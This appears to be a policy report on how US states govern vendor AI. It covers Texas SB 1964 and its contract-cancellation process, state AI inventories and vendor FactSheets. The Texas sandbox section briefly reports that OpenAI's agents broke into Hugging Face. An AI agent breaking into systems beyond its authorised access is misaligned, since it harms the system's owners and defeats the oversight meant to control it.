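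The chatbot could also change what kind of data the product handles. An employee asking about sick leave might describe a medical condition, and health information can require Authorized status. According to Route Fifty, North Carolina's policy requires the agency to confirm that the vendor can meet the higher standard before more sensitive data enters the product, so in practice someone has to anticipate what employees will type.

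If the chatbot tells an employee that she has 12 weeks of paid leave when she has eight, but the service encrypts the answer, logs it and shows it only to her, every control has worked and the product keeps its status. Nobody in the approval process has measured how often such errors happen. The agency will probably find out only if she complains or someone reads the logs.

A later model change might get even less attention. FedRAMP treats adding models to an approved AI service as a lesser change if no federal customer data reaches new services. That makes sense for security, because the data stays where it was, but a new model could answer the leave question differently.

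The agency could test the chatbot by giving it a few hundred past questions and comparing its answers with those staff gave. GovRAMP's guide recommends keeping AI features off until administrators are trained, which would leave time for this test. If the vendor turns the chatbot on by default, employees could rely on it before the agency has tested it.

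## The Texas law that lets agencies cancel AI contracts

TX-RAMP covers the security of cloud products, so a certified product can still wrongly turn people away from state benefits. Texas addresses AI in such decisions through a separate statute, Senate Bill 1964 (SB 1964), which took effect on September 1, 2025, and sets rules for how Texas governments use AI. The law has no fines, but an agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that breaks it, and the state can bar a vendor from state contracts if it has lost more than one this way.

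The House approved the bill 104 to 6, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 30 to 1, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) listed contract cancellation and referral to the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, among the provisions that would "help guarantee adherence" to the new standards. Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* recommended a no vote on free-enterprise and limited-government grounds, although most of the law's duties fall on government bodies rather than companies.

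### Which systems the law covers

SB 1964 defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from information how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. It therefore covers the fraud-scoring tools that California's generative AI rules don't cover. The law's strictest duties apply to a smaller group, called heightened scrutiny systems.

A heightened scrutiny system is "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or to be a "controlling factor" in one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similar effect on whether a person can get a government service, or on what terms.

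A factor can be controlling in two ways. It can be the "principal basis" for the decision, which means that the decision follows the system's output with no human involvement or without meaningful human thought. It can also be controlling if it is able to change the outcome. This second test is much wider, because a caseworker can study a file carefully and still be swayed by a score. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not by itself take a system out of the category.

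The law narrows the definition further by excluding systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The table shows how these tests apply to an agency that uses AI in its work on benefit claims.

| Use | Heightened scrutiny? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects every claim above a set fraud score | Yes | It decides alone |
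| Staff confirm its rejections without reading the files | Yes | Nobody gives the output meaningful thought |
| A caseworker weighs the score with other evidence | Arguable | The score can change the outcome, but the vendor may call it preparatory |
| Software copies dates and income from forms into a database | Probably not | Narrow procedural task |
| A caseworker asks a general chatbot whether to approve a claim | Probably not | The chatbot is not specifically intended for such decisions |

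The third case is probably the most common and the hardest to settle. The exclusions override the main definition, so a system may fall outside the category if its vendor can describe the score as preparation for the caseworker's own assessment, even if caseworkers nearly always follow the score. The law does not specify whether the vendor's or the agency's intention counts, and it has no procedure for settling disputes over classification. The vendor and the agency would both have less work if the system fell outside the category.

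The last case matters more as more government offices use assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers sell them for almost any task, so an employee can use one to help decide a claim without triggering the law's strictest duties.

### What agencies and vendors have to do

SB 1964 directed the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state IT office, to write a code of ethics for all AI systems and minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems. Both must align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and state agencies and local governments must adopt them. The code must cover subjects including human oversight, fairness and accuracy, privacy, and what people can do when something goes wrong.

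The minimum standards are more concrete. They must require an agency to assess a system's known security risks, performance metrics and transparency measures before deploying it. The agency must repeat the assessment after any material change to the system, its intended use or the government data it relies on. If a vendor made a material change to a heightened scrutiny system by switching its language model, the agency would have to reassess performance, even though the switch might get little attention in a security review. But the law sets no minimum level of performance, so an agency could document a high error rate and still use the system.

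The main duty for vendors is the impact assessment. The agency or the vendor must write one for each heightened scrutiny system, outlining the system's limitations, its information governance practices and the risk of "unlawful harm". The law defines unlawful harm as a consequential decision that illegally harms a member of a legally protected class, such as a racial group. If a tool tends to reject eligible people of every background, the assessment would therefore treat that mainly as a limitation. The assessment does not have to include test results.

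The law does not specify whether the agency or the vendor should write the assessment, so their contract has to. Nobody has to send DIR a copy unless it requests one. Assessments are exempt from the state's public information law, and an agency can withhold one without first asking the attorney general for a decision.

According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, written for a House committee, the Senate's version required an assessment for any AI system that a state agency deployed or used. The House limited this requirement to heightened scrutiny systems. It also removed a requirement that vendors tell people when they are dealing with AI, leaving that disclosure to agencies.

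### From a report to a cancelled contract

The law sets out each step of enforcement. Suppose a vendor sells a state agency a tool that scores benefit claims, and the contract makes the vendor responsible for the impact assessment. The agency later finds that the vendor never wrote one. With invented dates, the case could run like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | The agency reports the violation to DIR and the attorney general |
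| January 5, 2027 | The vendor receives a written notice from the attorney general, who has consulted DIR |
| February 4 | Last day for the vendor to respond or fix the violation |
| February 5 | The vendor receives the agency's notice that it intends to void the contract |
| March 7 | Last day to fix the violation |
| March 8 | The agency may void the contract and owes the vendor nothing further |
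| After a second voided contract | DIR must refer the vendor to the comptroller, who may bar it from state contracts |

Cancellation takes at least 62 days from the attorney general's notice. The whole process could take much longer, because the attorney general has no deadline for reviewing a report or sending a notice. The attorney general can also seek a court order to end a violation.

The wording of the first deadline may give vendors a way to stall. The agency sends its notice of intent if the vendor "fails to respond or cure", so a vendor could argue that a letter disputing the violation is enough to stop the process. To meet the second deadline, the vendor must cure the violation.

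Once the attorney general finds a violation, the notice must go out. If the vendor ignores it, the agency must threaten to void the contract, but it can choose whether to do so. An agency may keep software it depends on to pay benefits, as California's Franchise Tax Board depends on its call-center system. If the agency doesn't void the contract, the violation doesn't count toward debarment.

The comptroller also decides whether to bar a vendor after a referral, within limits that courts place on debarment. A bar would cover every state agency, so it is a much bigger threat than losing one contract, but it would apply to the company that signed the contracts. If a reseller or a small software firm lost two contracts over a tool built on another company's model, the model's developer could keep selling to Texas through other vendors.

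### What counts as a violation

Cancellation requires the attorney general to find that the vendor violated the AI provisions of SB 1964, and those provisions put few duties directly on vendors. Vendors share the duty to assess heightened scrutiny systems, must give DIR a copy of the assessment on request, and must report violations they learn of. Vendors in the state's testing program have some further duties. Most of the rest of the law applies to agencies and DIR.

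The law defines unlawful harm but has no clause forbidding a vendor to cause it. If someone complains that a system discriminated, the attorney general can use the law's enforcement process only if the complaint is substantiated and the AI provisions were also violated. A vendor could honestly assess the risk that its tool would treat older applicants unfairly, and sell a tool that did so, without clearly breaking any duty the law places on vendors, though ordinary civil rights law would still apply.

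An agency can partly fill this gap through its contract. The law directs DIR to issue guidelines on reducing unlawful harm by contractually requiring vendors to use a risk management framework. A vendor that ignored such a clause would breach its contract, and the agency could use whatever remedies the contract provides. It is less clear whether the breach would also violate SB 1964 and count toward debarment.

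### The first fifteen months

DIR's board adopted the code of ethics and minimum standards in February 2026, placing them in a new part of the Texas Administrative Code, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The rules cover agencies that procure, develop, deploy or use AI, so vendors will mostly encounter them as terms in solicitations and contracts. A DIR official told the board in May that state agencies were expected to adopt AI ethics policies by August.

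Agencies and local governments must post a notice called AI System Facts wherever they use a public-facing AI system or one that is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. The notice describes the system in general terms and lists its data sources and the steps taken to comply with privacy law and ethics standards. Someone who loses a benefit might learn from it that AI was involved.

Agencies do not have to send completed notices to DIR for review, Industry Insider reported. Training providers, however, have to apply to DIR to have their courses certified. By early May, DIR had certified 57 courses and rejected 21 that did not meet the state's standard.

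Anyone harmed by an AI system can complain to the attorney general, who must pass the complaint to DIR. An undated version of the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs AI complaints to the form for privacy violations by businesses, and that form asks for the company's name and full address. A person who was refused a benefit knows which agency refused it but may not know who made the software, and SB 1964 does not require the public notice to name the vendor. The complaints are public, unlike the impact assessments that might explain what went wrong.

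No notice of violation or cancelled contract under SB 1964 appears to be public. Neither does the attorney general's first report to the legislature on complaints and enforcement, which was due on November 30, 2026. The lack of public cases does not show that vendors are complying, because the law is new, many older contracts may not mention it, and agencies may have resolved problems with vendors informally.

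### Fixed steps, private paperwork

The law's strongest feature is that vendors know the consequences in advance. California's contract terms let departments end a contract over undisclosed AI, but the Texas law sets out how a vendor that breaks one duty can lose all state business. Because it is a statute, a new governor or chief information officer cannot quietly drop it, as California dropped its disclosure form after less than a year.

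Giving vendors time to fix violations is also reasonable, because cancelling a contract can hurt the people an agency serves, especially if staff have no other way to process claims. A vendor that can save its contract by correcting a fault has more reason to correct it than to fight the finding.

But a vendor can easily cure some violations. In the example above, it could write the missing assessment in a few weeks and face no penalty, even if the agency had been using the tool for a year. It could do the same at another agency, because only voided contracts lead to a referral. A cure does not compensate anyone the tool wrongly turned down in the meantime.

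The bigger weakness is that enforcement depends on vendors reporting their own violations and agencies reporting vendors they chose. A vendor's report starts the process that could end its contract, and an agency's report could expose its own failure to check the system. Failing to report is also a violation, but someone has to discover it first.

DIR could find problems by requesting assessments at random and comparing them with agencies' experience. The law allows this but does not require it, and DIR may not have the staff to do much of it. Industry Insider's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reported that DIR's budget request for 2028–29 includes about $7.1 million for AI work, which must also cover its other AI duties.

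Like California's risk assessments, the Texas assessments are closed to outsiders who might spot mistakes. Vendors will probably describe their systems' weaknesses more frankly if plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read the assessments. But the legislature could have protected security details and still required a public summary of each system's known limits.

The law also created an advisory board, which is unlikely to act as a critic. The governor or the governor's designee appoints all eight members. Six represent state agencies, and the other two are members of the public with expertise in technology. The board's duties include helping agencies buy AI more easily and recommending the removal of rules that restrict innovation.

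### Testing systems in the sandbox

The sandbox is the part of the law most likely to produce test results. It lets vendors test AI with public bodies for a limited time without fully complying with rules that would otherwise apply. The law leaves the Texas Department of Information Resources to explain which rules the sandbox relaxes.

A vendor must already be registered with DIR as a technology contractor. Its application includes a description of the system and its intended use, an assessment of the risks to the public, and a plan for dealing with harm that appears during testing. Vendors and agencies then report to DIR every quarter on how the system performed and what they did to reduce risks. The state could learn much more from these reports than from an impact assessment, which can describe a system's limits without measuring them.

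The relaxed rules carry some risk for the public. The definition of unlawful harm excludes the use of a heightened scrutiny system solely for testing before deployment. That makes sense if the vendor is running old claims through its software and nobody acts on the answers, but it would be much harder to defend if agencies used a test system's output in live cases.

DIR tried the sandbox internally first. By August 2026 it was in the early stages of work with six agencies, and several others had shown interest, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Board members asked about security after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tony Sauerhoff, the state's chief information officer, said DIR knew of no AI-related breaches, keeps test environments separate from other systems, and can delete them and their data afterwards.

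The sandbox could also favor vendors that take part, since they learn an agency's needs before it issues a solicitation. Publishing the performance results would reduce that advantage and help other agencies. DIR had to report to the legislature on the program by November 30, 2026, but the law requires the report to cover only participation, outcomes and recommendations, so it may not include results for individual systems.

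### House Bill 149

Texas also passed a law in 2025 that reaches companies with no state contracts. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas or does business there. It bans developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Government bodies face further limits, including a ban on social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

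| | SB 1964 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Vendors to state agencies | Companies that develop or deploy AI in Texas or do business there |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days, then another 30 | 60 days |
| Penalty | Lost contract, possible debarment | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Sandbox | Registered contractors working with public bodies | Private companies, normally for up to 36 months |

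HB 149 has larger direct penalties, but it requires proof of intent to discriminate, so a system does not violate it just by hurting one group more than another. A state vendor whose scoring tool accidentally rejected too many older applicants might avoid penalties under both laws if someone had written the assessment that SB 1964 requires.

HB 149 gives the attorney general better access to evidence than SB 1964 does. After a complaint, the office can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the company monitors it. The laws differ more in how they treat companies that look for their own faults. Under HB 149, a company cannot be held liable for a violation it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. SB 1964 has no such protection and requires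 state vendors to report violations they find, which gives them less reason to look.

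## State inventories of AI systems

SB 1964 lets Texas cancel a vendor's contract, but the agency first has to know that the product contains AI and how staff use it. Many states try to collect this information in an AI inventory, a list of the AI systems that state agencies use. In an older count, Government Technology found at least 13 states that required one.

An inventory shows officials and the public which AI systems agencies have, including those that arrived through a software update or a free account. It can also lead to assessments if the state examines every system on the list. Vendors might test their products if they expect to see them listed as untested.

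Inventories don't work if agencies leave systems out. California's first inventory, published in January 2025, was empty, although state agencies had for years been using software to score prisoners and benefit claims.

### What the lists record

*Public Act No. 23-16* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023) requires Connecticut to publish an inventory of its AI systems every year. For each system, the state lists the vendor, a description, and whether agencies use it to "independently make, inform, or materially support a decision", according to the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services. It also lists whether the system had an impact assessment before agencies began using it. Since February 2024, the department has also had to keep assessing the listed systems so that none causes unlawful discrimination.

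Vermont's older inventory law requires much more information. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, in force since July 2022, each entry must cover what the system could do beyond its planned use, the data it takes in and produces, who else will have access, and what it costs. The entry must also give the system's status on bias, which can be that an independent outsider has tested it, that it is known to be biased, or that nobody has tested it.

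New York's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (NY Open Data, 2025) lists the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and purpose of each system, but has no field for testing or assessment.

| State | Latest public list | Vendor | Underlying model | Testing or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6 systems in use, 1 in development, 1 dropped (June 2026) | No field, but often clear from the system's name | No field; two entries mention OpenAI or GPT without a version | Agencies describe their safeguards |
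| Connecticut | 28 systems (undated web page) | Yes | No | Yes or no: impact assessment before use |
| Vermont | 26 systems (January 2026) | Yes | In a few entries | Status of third-party bias testing |
| New York | 19 systems (December 2025) | Yes | No | None |
| Maryland | None on the state's page in January 2026 | The law requires it | Agencies must obtain it, but it is not on a public list | The law requires agencies to record whether an assessment took place |

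The lists are not always kept carefully. Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*, whose open-data record last changed in December 2025, misspells the video tool Vyond in two different ways in one entry. In the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report*, some fields contain only "nan", a computer code for missing data, and the entries for the state's tax fraud software and its ChatVT assistant omit the cost information that the law requires.

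Vermont names the models behind some of its tools, listing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for its Azure OpenAI service and GPT-4 for ChatVT. These models were all old by January 2026, so the entries may be out of date. For most products on these lists, an official looking for a banned Chinese model would still have to ask the vendor.

Texas collects similar information but does not appear to publish a statewide list. A 2023 law, House Bill 2060, required agencies to report their automated decision systems by July 1, 2024. Senate Bill 1964 then added AI systems to the technology reviews that agencies complete every two years and required agencies to identify heightened scrutiny systems separately.

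### How California counted none

*California AB 302* (2023), an Assembly bill that Governor Newsom signed on October 13, requires the California Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose, and to report to the legislature every year until 2029. The inventory covers older scoring software as well as generative AI. It does not cover the University of California, the courts, the legislature, most state boards, or cities, counties and school districts.

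A system counts only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps officials make a decision or replaces their judgment. The decision must also have a "legal or similarly significant effect". The law gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples.

The California Department of Technology emailed the definition of a high-risk automated decision system to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. According to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

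Some well-known systems seemed to fit. The corrections department used COMPAS, as state regulations required, to rate incarcerated people's needs and risks. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. CalMatters (2025) reported that the department paused payments on 1.1 million claims over the 2020 holidays, and that about 600,000 of them later proved legitimate.

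Both departments had answered no. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that his department relied on them to report accurately. Even when the department knew about a contract, he said, it did not know whether or how the agency was using the product.

The definition left room for such answers, because officials can disagree about whether a score that only prompts further checks has a significant effect on someone. An undated version of the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers. But it also gives worked examples, one of which classifies AI as high risk when staff rely on its recommendations to approve or deny benefits. An agency using such a system could not easily claim that the definition was unclear.

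Agencies also had less work to do if they reported no systems, because they only had to return the form. For each system they reported, they had to describe the personal data it used and the steps taken to reduce discrimination and error. The law sets no penalty for a wrong answer.

The department did little to check the answers. Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law asked for its records and received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, they wrote in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026). The department reported a 97 percent response rate, but that rate doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. It could have found COMPAS by comparing the answers with the state's own regulations.

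Legislative staff had estimated that a separate bill requiring agencies to assess algorithms behind "consequential" decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is hard to explain if the state had no such algorithms. Porat told CalMatters that he could not fully explain the difference, but said agencies might have been considering future systems.

### Six systems a year later

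In June 2026, the state acknowledged six high-risk systems in use, including some that it had left out a year earlier, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). They belong to three agencies:

| System | Agency | Supplier | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Northpointe, now Equivant | Rates needs from a 74-question interview and guides referrals to treatment and other programs |
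| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | State tool that UC Irvine researchers checked | Predicts the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | None named | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
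| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Turnitin | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Thomson Reuters | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk |

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) also listed two systems that were not in use. The Department of Cannabis Control was developing a tool that uses OpenAI's technology to judge whether cannabis packaging appeals to children. A California State University campus had tried using a customized GPT to screen job applications and dropped it in October 2025.

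The descriptions are more useful to a lawyer or legislator than a count of systems. For example, someone with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment cannot join the community reentry programs, which let people serve the end of a sentence outside prison. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a person who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

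The Department of Technology told the legislature that it had surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported systems. The total was lower mainly because the department counted the state university as one agency instead of by campus. Officials asked whether the agency had the automated features turned on, whether the output affected individual people, and whether staff used it for an immediate decision or as one part of a longer review.

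These interviews could lead agencies to remove a system from the list but were much less likely to lead them to add one. Six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the department agreed each time. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as those of a cybersecurity monitor at the stem cell agency and traffic research tools at Caltrans. But the department described no similar questioning of agencies that had reported nothing, though those agencies could file a late response if they realized they had missed something.

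The report does not explain why the corrections and employment departments changed their answers. CalMatters had named both departments' systems in May 2025, so press coverage may have influenced the changes as much as the survey did. The employment department had refused that spring to confirm whether it still used the fraud software, saying that details could help criminals. A year later the state published the product's name, vendor and purpose.

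The inventory is probably still missing some systems. Copeland and Glaberson point to an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and to a model that predicts the risk level of people on Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program. Both seem to fit the law's reference to health care. CalMatters also noted that the Poppy assistant and the university's ChatGPT contract were missing. These are weaker examples, because a general assistant becomes high risk only when someone uses it for a high-risk decision.

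California has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which Newsom ordered in 2023. The Department of Technology refused to give it to CalMatters, and the state's chief information security officer called releasing it an unnecessary security risk.

### One fraud score, several definitions

Suppose a state buys software that scores each claim or tax return for fraud. A clerk holds those with high scores for investigation but can override the software and release the money. Whether this system appears in an inventory depends on the state, the kind of payment and how the software calculates the score.

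Vermont's inventory law covers any algorithm that uses data analytics to make or support a government decision. The state's inventory includes GenTax, a system from the vendor FAST that scores tax returns and holds suspicious ones for later processing. Vermont records it as support for a human decision, with an "indirect" effect on residents and no bias test.

California's inventory includes the unemployment fraud software even though a person reviews all its output, so a human override does not exempt a system. Similar software for tax fraud would probably be left out, because the Department of Technology's 2026 report gives "tax-related" systems as an example of what falls outside the law's six categories. That reading is questionable, since the law introduces the categories with the word "including", and unemployment insurance is not among them either. The employment department supplied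 its own category, and a tax agency could presumably do the same to report its software.

New York covers AI that would "meaningfully influence" activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights, which should include a fraud score. But the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* excludes systems that only follow preset rules. Vermont classifies GenTax as rules-based. If that label is accurate, New York could leave out the same product, even though the taxpayer waits for the refund whether the software learned from old cases or followed a programmer's rules.

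| State | Score learned from past benefit claims | Fixed-rule score for tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| California | Listed | Probably missed |
| Connecticut | Listed, but perhaps marked as not involved in decisions | Unclear, since the definition stresses learning but the list includes simple tools |
| Vermont | Listed | Listed |
| New York | Listed | Probably missed |
| Texas | Reported to the state; heightened scrutiny is arguable | Probably missed |

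Connecticut's list has a different problem. It marks only one product, the cybersecurity tool CrowdStrike, "Yes" under "Decision Making". It marks "No" for the Kelmar Fraud Index, which the treasurer's office uses to look for fraud in claims, and for software that grades students' written test responses, whose scores teachers can accept or override. Both seem to inform a decision, which is enough for a "Yes" under the state's own description of the field. Perhaps agencies went by the short heading and answered "Yes" only for software that decides alone.

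A reader who filtered Connecticut's list for decision-making systems would therefore miss the ones most likely to affect a resident. On the full list, those systems appear among Grammarly, Microsoft Teams and the design tool Canva. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services raised a similar concern in its *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022), where it asked for a narrower definition because the existing one covered spreadsheets and personal productivity tools. Legislators have not changed the definition, but the agency leaves out products such as spell checkers and spam filters anyway.

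A broad definition of AI systems, with a field that accurately records each system's role in decisions, would work better than a narrow one. Officials could use that field to sort the longer list, whereas a narrow definition would leave some systems unreported.

### What New York left out

New York's first AI inventory, published on December 30, 2025, included 19 systems from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. Jie Jenny Zou of New York Focus compared it with contracts and public statements in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026). Zou found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had reported tools for checking documents and translating forms but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. State auditors had already found that the department had exempted this software from AI oversight, although the state IT office disagreed, Government Technology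 reported.

The State Police were also absent from the inventory, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The state's homeland security department listed the same product, so at least part of the difference comes from how the two agencies reported it. State Police officials told Zou that they use Dataminr only for notifications.

Some omissions may be deliberate, because the state IT office can withhold entries for security or privacy reasons. It has not disclosed how many it withheld. Its director, Dru Rai, told legislators he would guess the list was "smaller than it should be". The office also attached a disclaimer that it had not independently validated the entries.

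In June 2026 the office narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" but did not make clear whether bodies like the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still have to report. It also told Zou that it had given agencies more training and documentation. The next list is due on December 30, 2026, and checking it for the motor vehicle department's facial recognition should be an easy way to test whether reporting has improved.

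### Whether a listing changes anything

There seems to be no public case of an inventory stopping a purchase, ending the use of a system or leading a vendor to run a test. The closest is the university's hiring tool, but the campus dropped it after a few months of trials, and the state gave no reason.

Vermont offers some evidence that listing AI systems does not by itself lead to testing. Its December 2022 inventory marked the login service Okta and the document scanner OnBase "Not tested" for bias, and both were still marked that way in January 2026. Bias may matter little for a document scanner, but it matters more for GenTax, which was on the list by January 2024, according to the Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*. GenTax still had not been independently tested two years later.

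States also keep using systems with known faults. California State University reported that outside studies had found AI-writing detectors can wrongly flag students, especially non-native English speakers. It still uses Turnitin's detector, with human review before any discipline. Vermont recorded known biases in the GPT models behind its assistants and addresses them through staff guidelines.

Vermont's AI division must review the state's inventory for effects on residents' legal rights and for risks to the state, according to the Vermont General Assembly. The Agency of Digital Services may lack the power to do more than this. A 2026 bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services*, would have let the agency request, but not require, an end to the use of a hazardous system.

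Connecticut marks all 28 of its systems as having had an impact assessment. The state calls its inventory a list of approved systems and evaluates new uses of AI before agencies adopt them, according to the State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government*. The process may well have stopped some products, but rejected products never appear on the list. Because every listed system is marked as assessed, the marking also gives vendors no reason to do better than their competitors.

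In New York, the inventory did help a reporter link state systems to lawsuits. The Labor Department matches job seekers with openings using Eightfold, a hiring platform being sued over its screening practices. The department had done a risk assessment and told Zou that the product improves job matching. When a state senator asked Rai how his office was managing such risks, he said the Labor Department was responsible. The June 2026 policy then removed a requirement that some agencies, including the Labor Department, assess risks with his office.

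Copeland and Glaberson argue that the problem with transparency laws goes beyond inaccurate counts, because the laws take for granted that agencies may adopt these systems and then create a bureaucracy that makes them seem normal. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, told Zou that nobody can weigh the benefits or risks of government AI without knowing where agencies use it. California's experience supports Langevin. The state's implausible count of zero gave journalists something specific to challenge, and the state eventually published details of systems it had not reported. But the critics are right that disclosure has not yet had visible consequences for the systems. A California bill to stop state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems died in May 2026, a month before the second list appeared.

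Maryland has tied its inventory most closely to purchasing. Every new purchase of an AI-enabled product must go through the state IT office's standard intake process, according to the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Inventory*, so the state learns about a system before an agency buys it. The department's *AI Responsible Use Policy* also directs agencies to obtain technical documentation, including which model a product uses. The intake process could still miss free tools and AI features added by an update.

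Maryland's agencies also have to assess the high-risk systems they list. Their first inventories were due December 1, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3.5-803*. Assessments are due by December 31, 2026, for systems bought since February 1, 2026, and by July 1, 2027, for older ones, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803*. An agency may therefore assess even a newer system months after signing the contract, when it has less power to make the vendor fix any problems it finds.

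## What vendors will tell public buyers about testing

An agency has the most power over a vendor before it signs a contract, while it can still buy from someone else. It can use that time to ask how the vendor tested its product. The most direct evidence of how vendors respond comes from interviews with purchasing staff and the forms that vendors filled in. Most of this evidence is about cities, but cities and states often buy the same products.

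### The FactSheet and the vendor agreement

When San José city staff asked companies in 2023 for more information about privacy and data use in their products, the companies were hesitant to provide it. Other governments had the same problem, so San José organized a meeting that November, and about 50 agencies joined, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. The group became the GovAI Coalition, and in March 2024 it published templates that any public body could use.

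One template is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a vendor answers for each product. The current version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, covers testing in much more detail than California's retired disclosure form or GovRAMP's AI questions:

| Subject | What the vendor has to explain |
|---|---|
| Training data | What data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained all the data legally |
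| Test data | What data it tested the system on, and under what conditions |
| Performance | Its performance measures, its current results, and how the buyer can monitor performance in use |
| Bias | What biases the tool has and how the vendor manages them |
| Errors | When the system performs poorly and what kinds of errors it makes |
| Monitoring | How it detects problems such as false positives and hallucinations |
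| Studies | Whether it or an outside party has studied bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can see the results |

The form has no pass mark, and a vendor can answer in as much or as little detail as it likes.

Another template, the vendor agreement, is a set of clauses that an agency can add to a contract. According to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), the clauses require the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix the problems those incidents reveal, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities in the study planned to adopt only the parts of the templates that mattered most to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the FactSheet and the contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI, though one of the article's authors works for San José.

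### How many agencies and vendors take part

By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The public member list in *Join the Coalition* includes the state IT offices of Texas, North Carolina, Washington and Oregon. Membership is a poor measure of how many agencies use the FactSheet, because members can decide whether to adopt it.

Far fewer vendors have completed the form. The GovAI Coalition (2024) named the first 13 in June 2024: BuildCheck AI, Citibot, City Detect, City Innovate, CivCheck, CogAbility, Hamlet, Hazel AI Technologies, Intraedge, Marketplace.city, Policereports.ai, Trusted AI and Wordly. None develops a leading general-purpose model. Another 40 vendors were completing the form, and the coalition hoped to collect 100 FactSheets within a year, but fourteen months later it had just over 50. Some vendors may have sent the form directly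 to a buyer without adding it to the coalition's registry.

Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, state agencies assess a vendor's model transparency, bias testing, security and training data during a purchase and use the findings to set contract requirements. The D.C. government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a factsheet template and advice on monitoring a tool after purchase. San Francisco law requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about AI systems in use, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The law exempts systems used only for internal administration or cybersecurity.

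### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, analyzed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it used "tens of thousands of images".

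Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Some vendors that gave numbers left out the information needed to interpret them. One reported 90 percent accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test data. Another reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write a report, which does not show whether the reports were good. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test.

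An early version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a sample for vendors to follow, completed by a fictitious company. The sample included three numerical results for a tool that classifies sounds and a disclosure that nobody had evaluated one possible source of bias.

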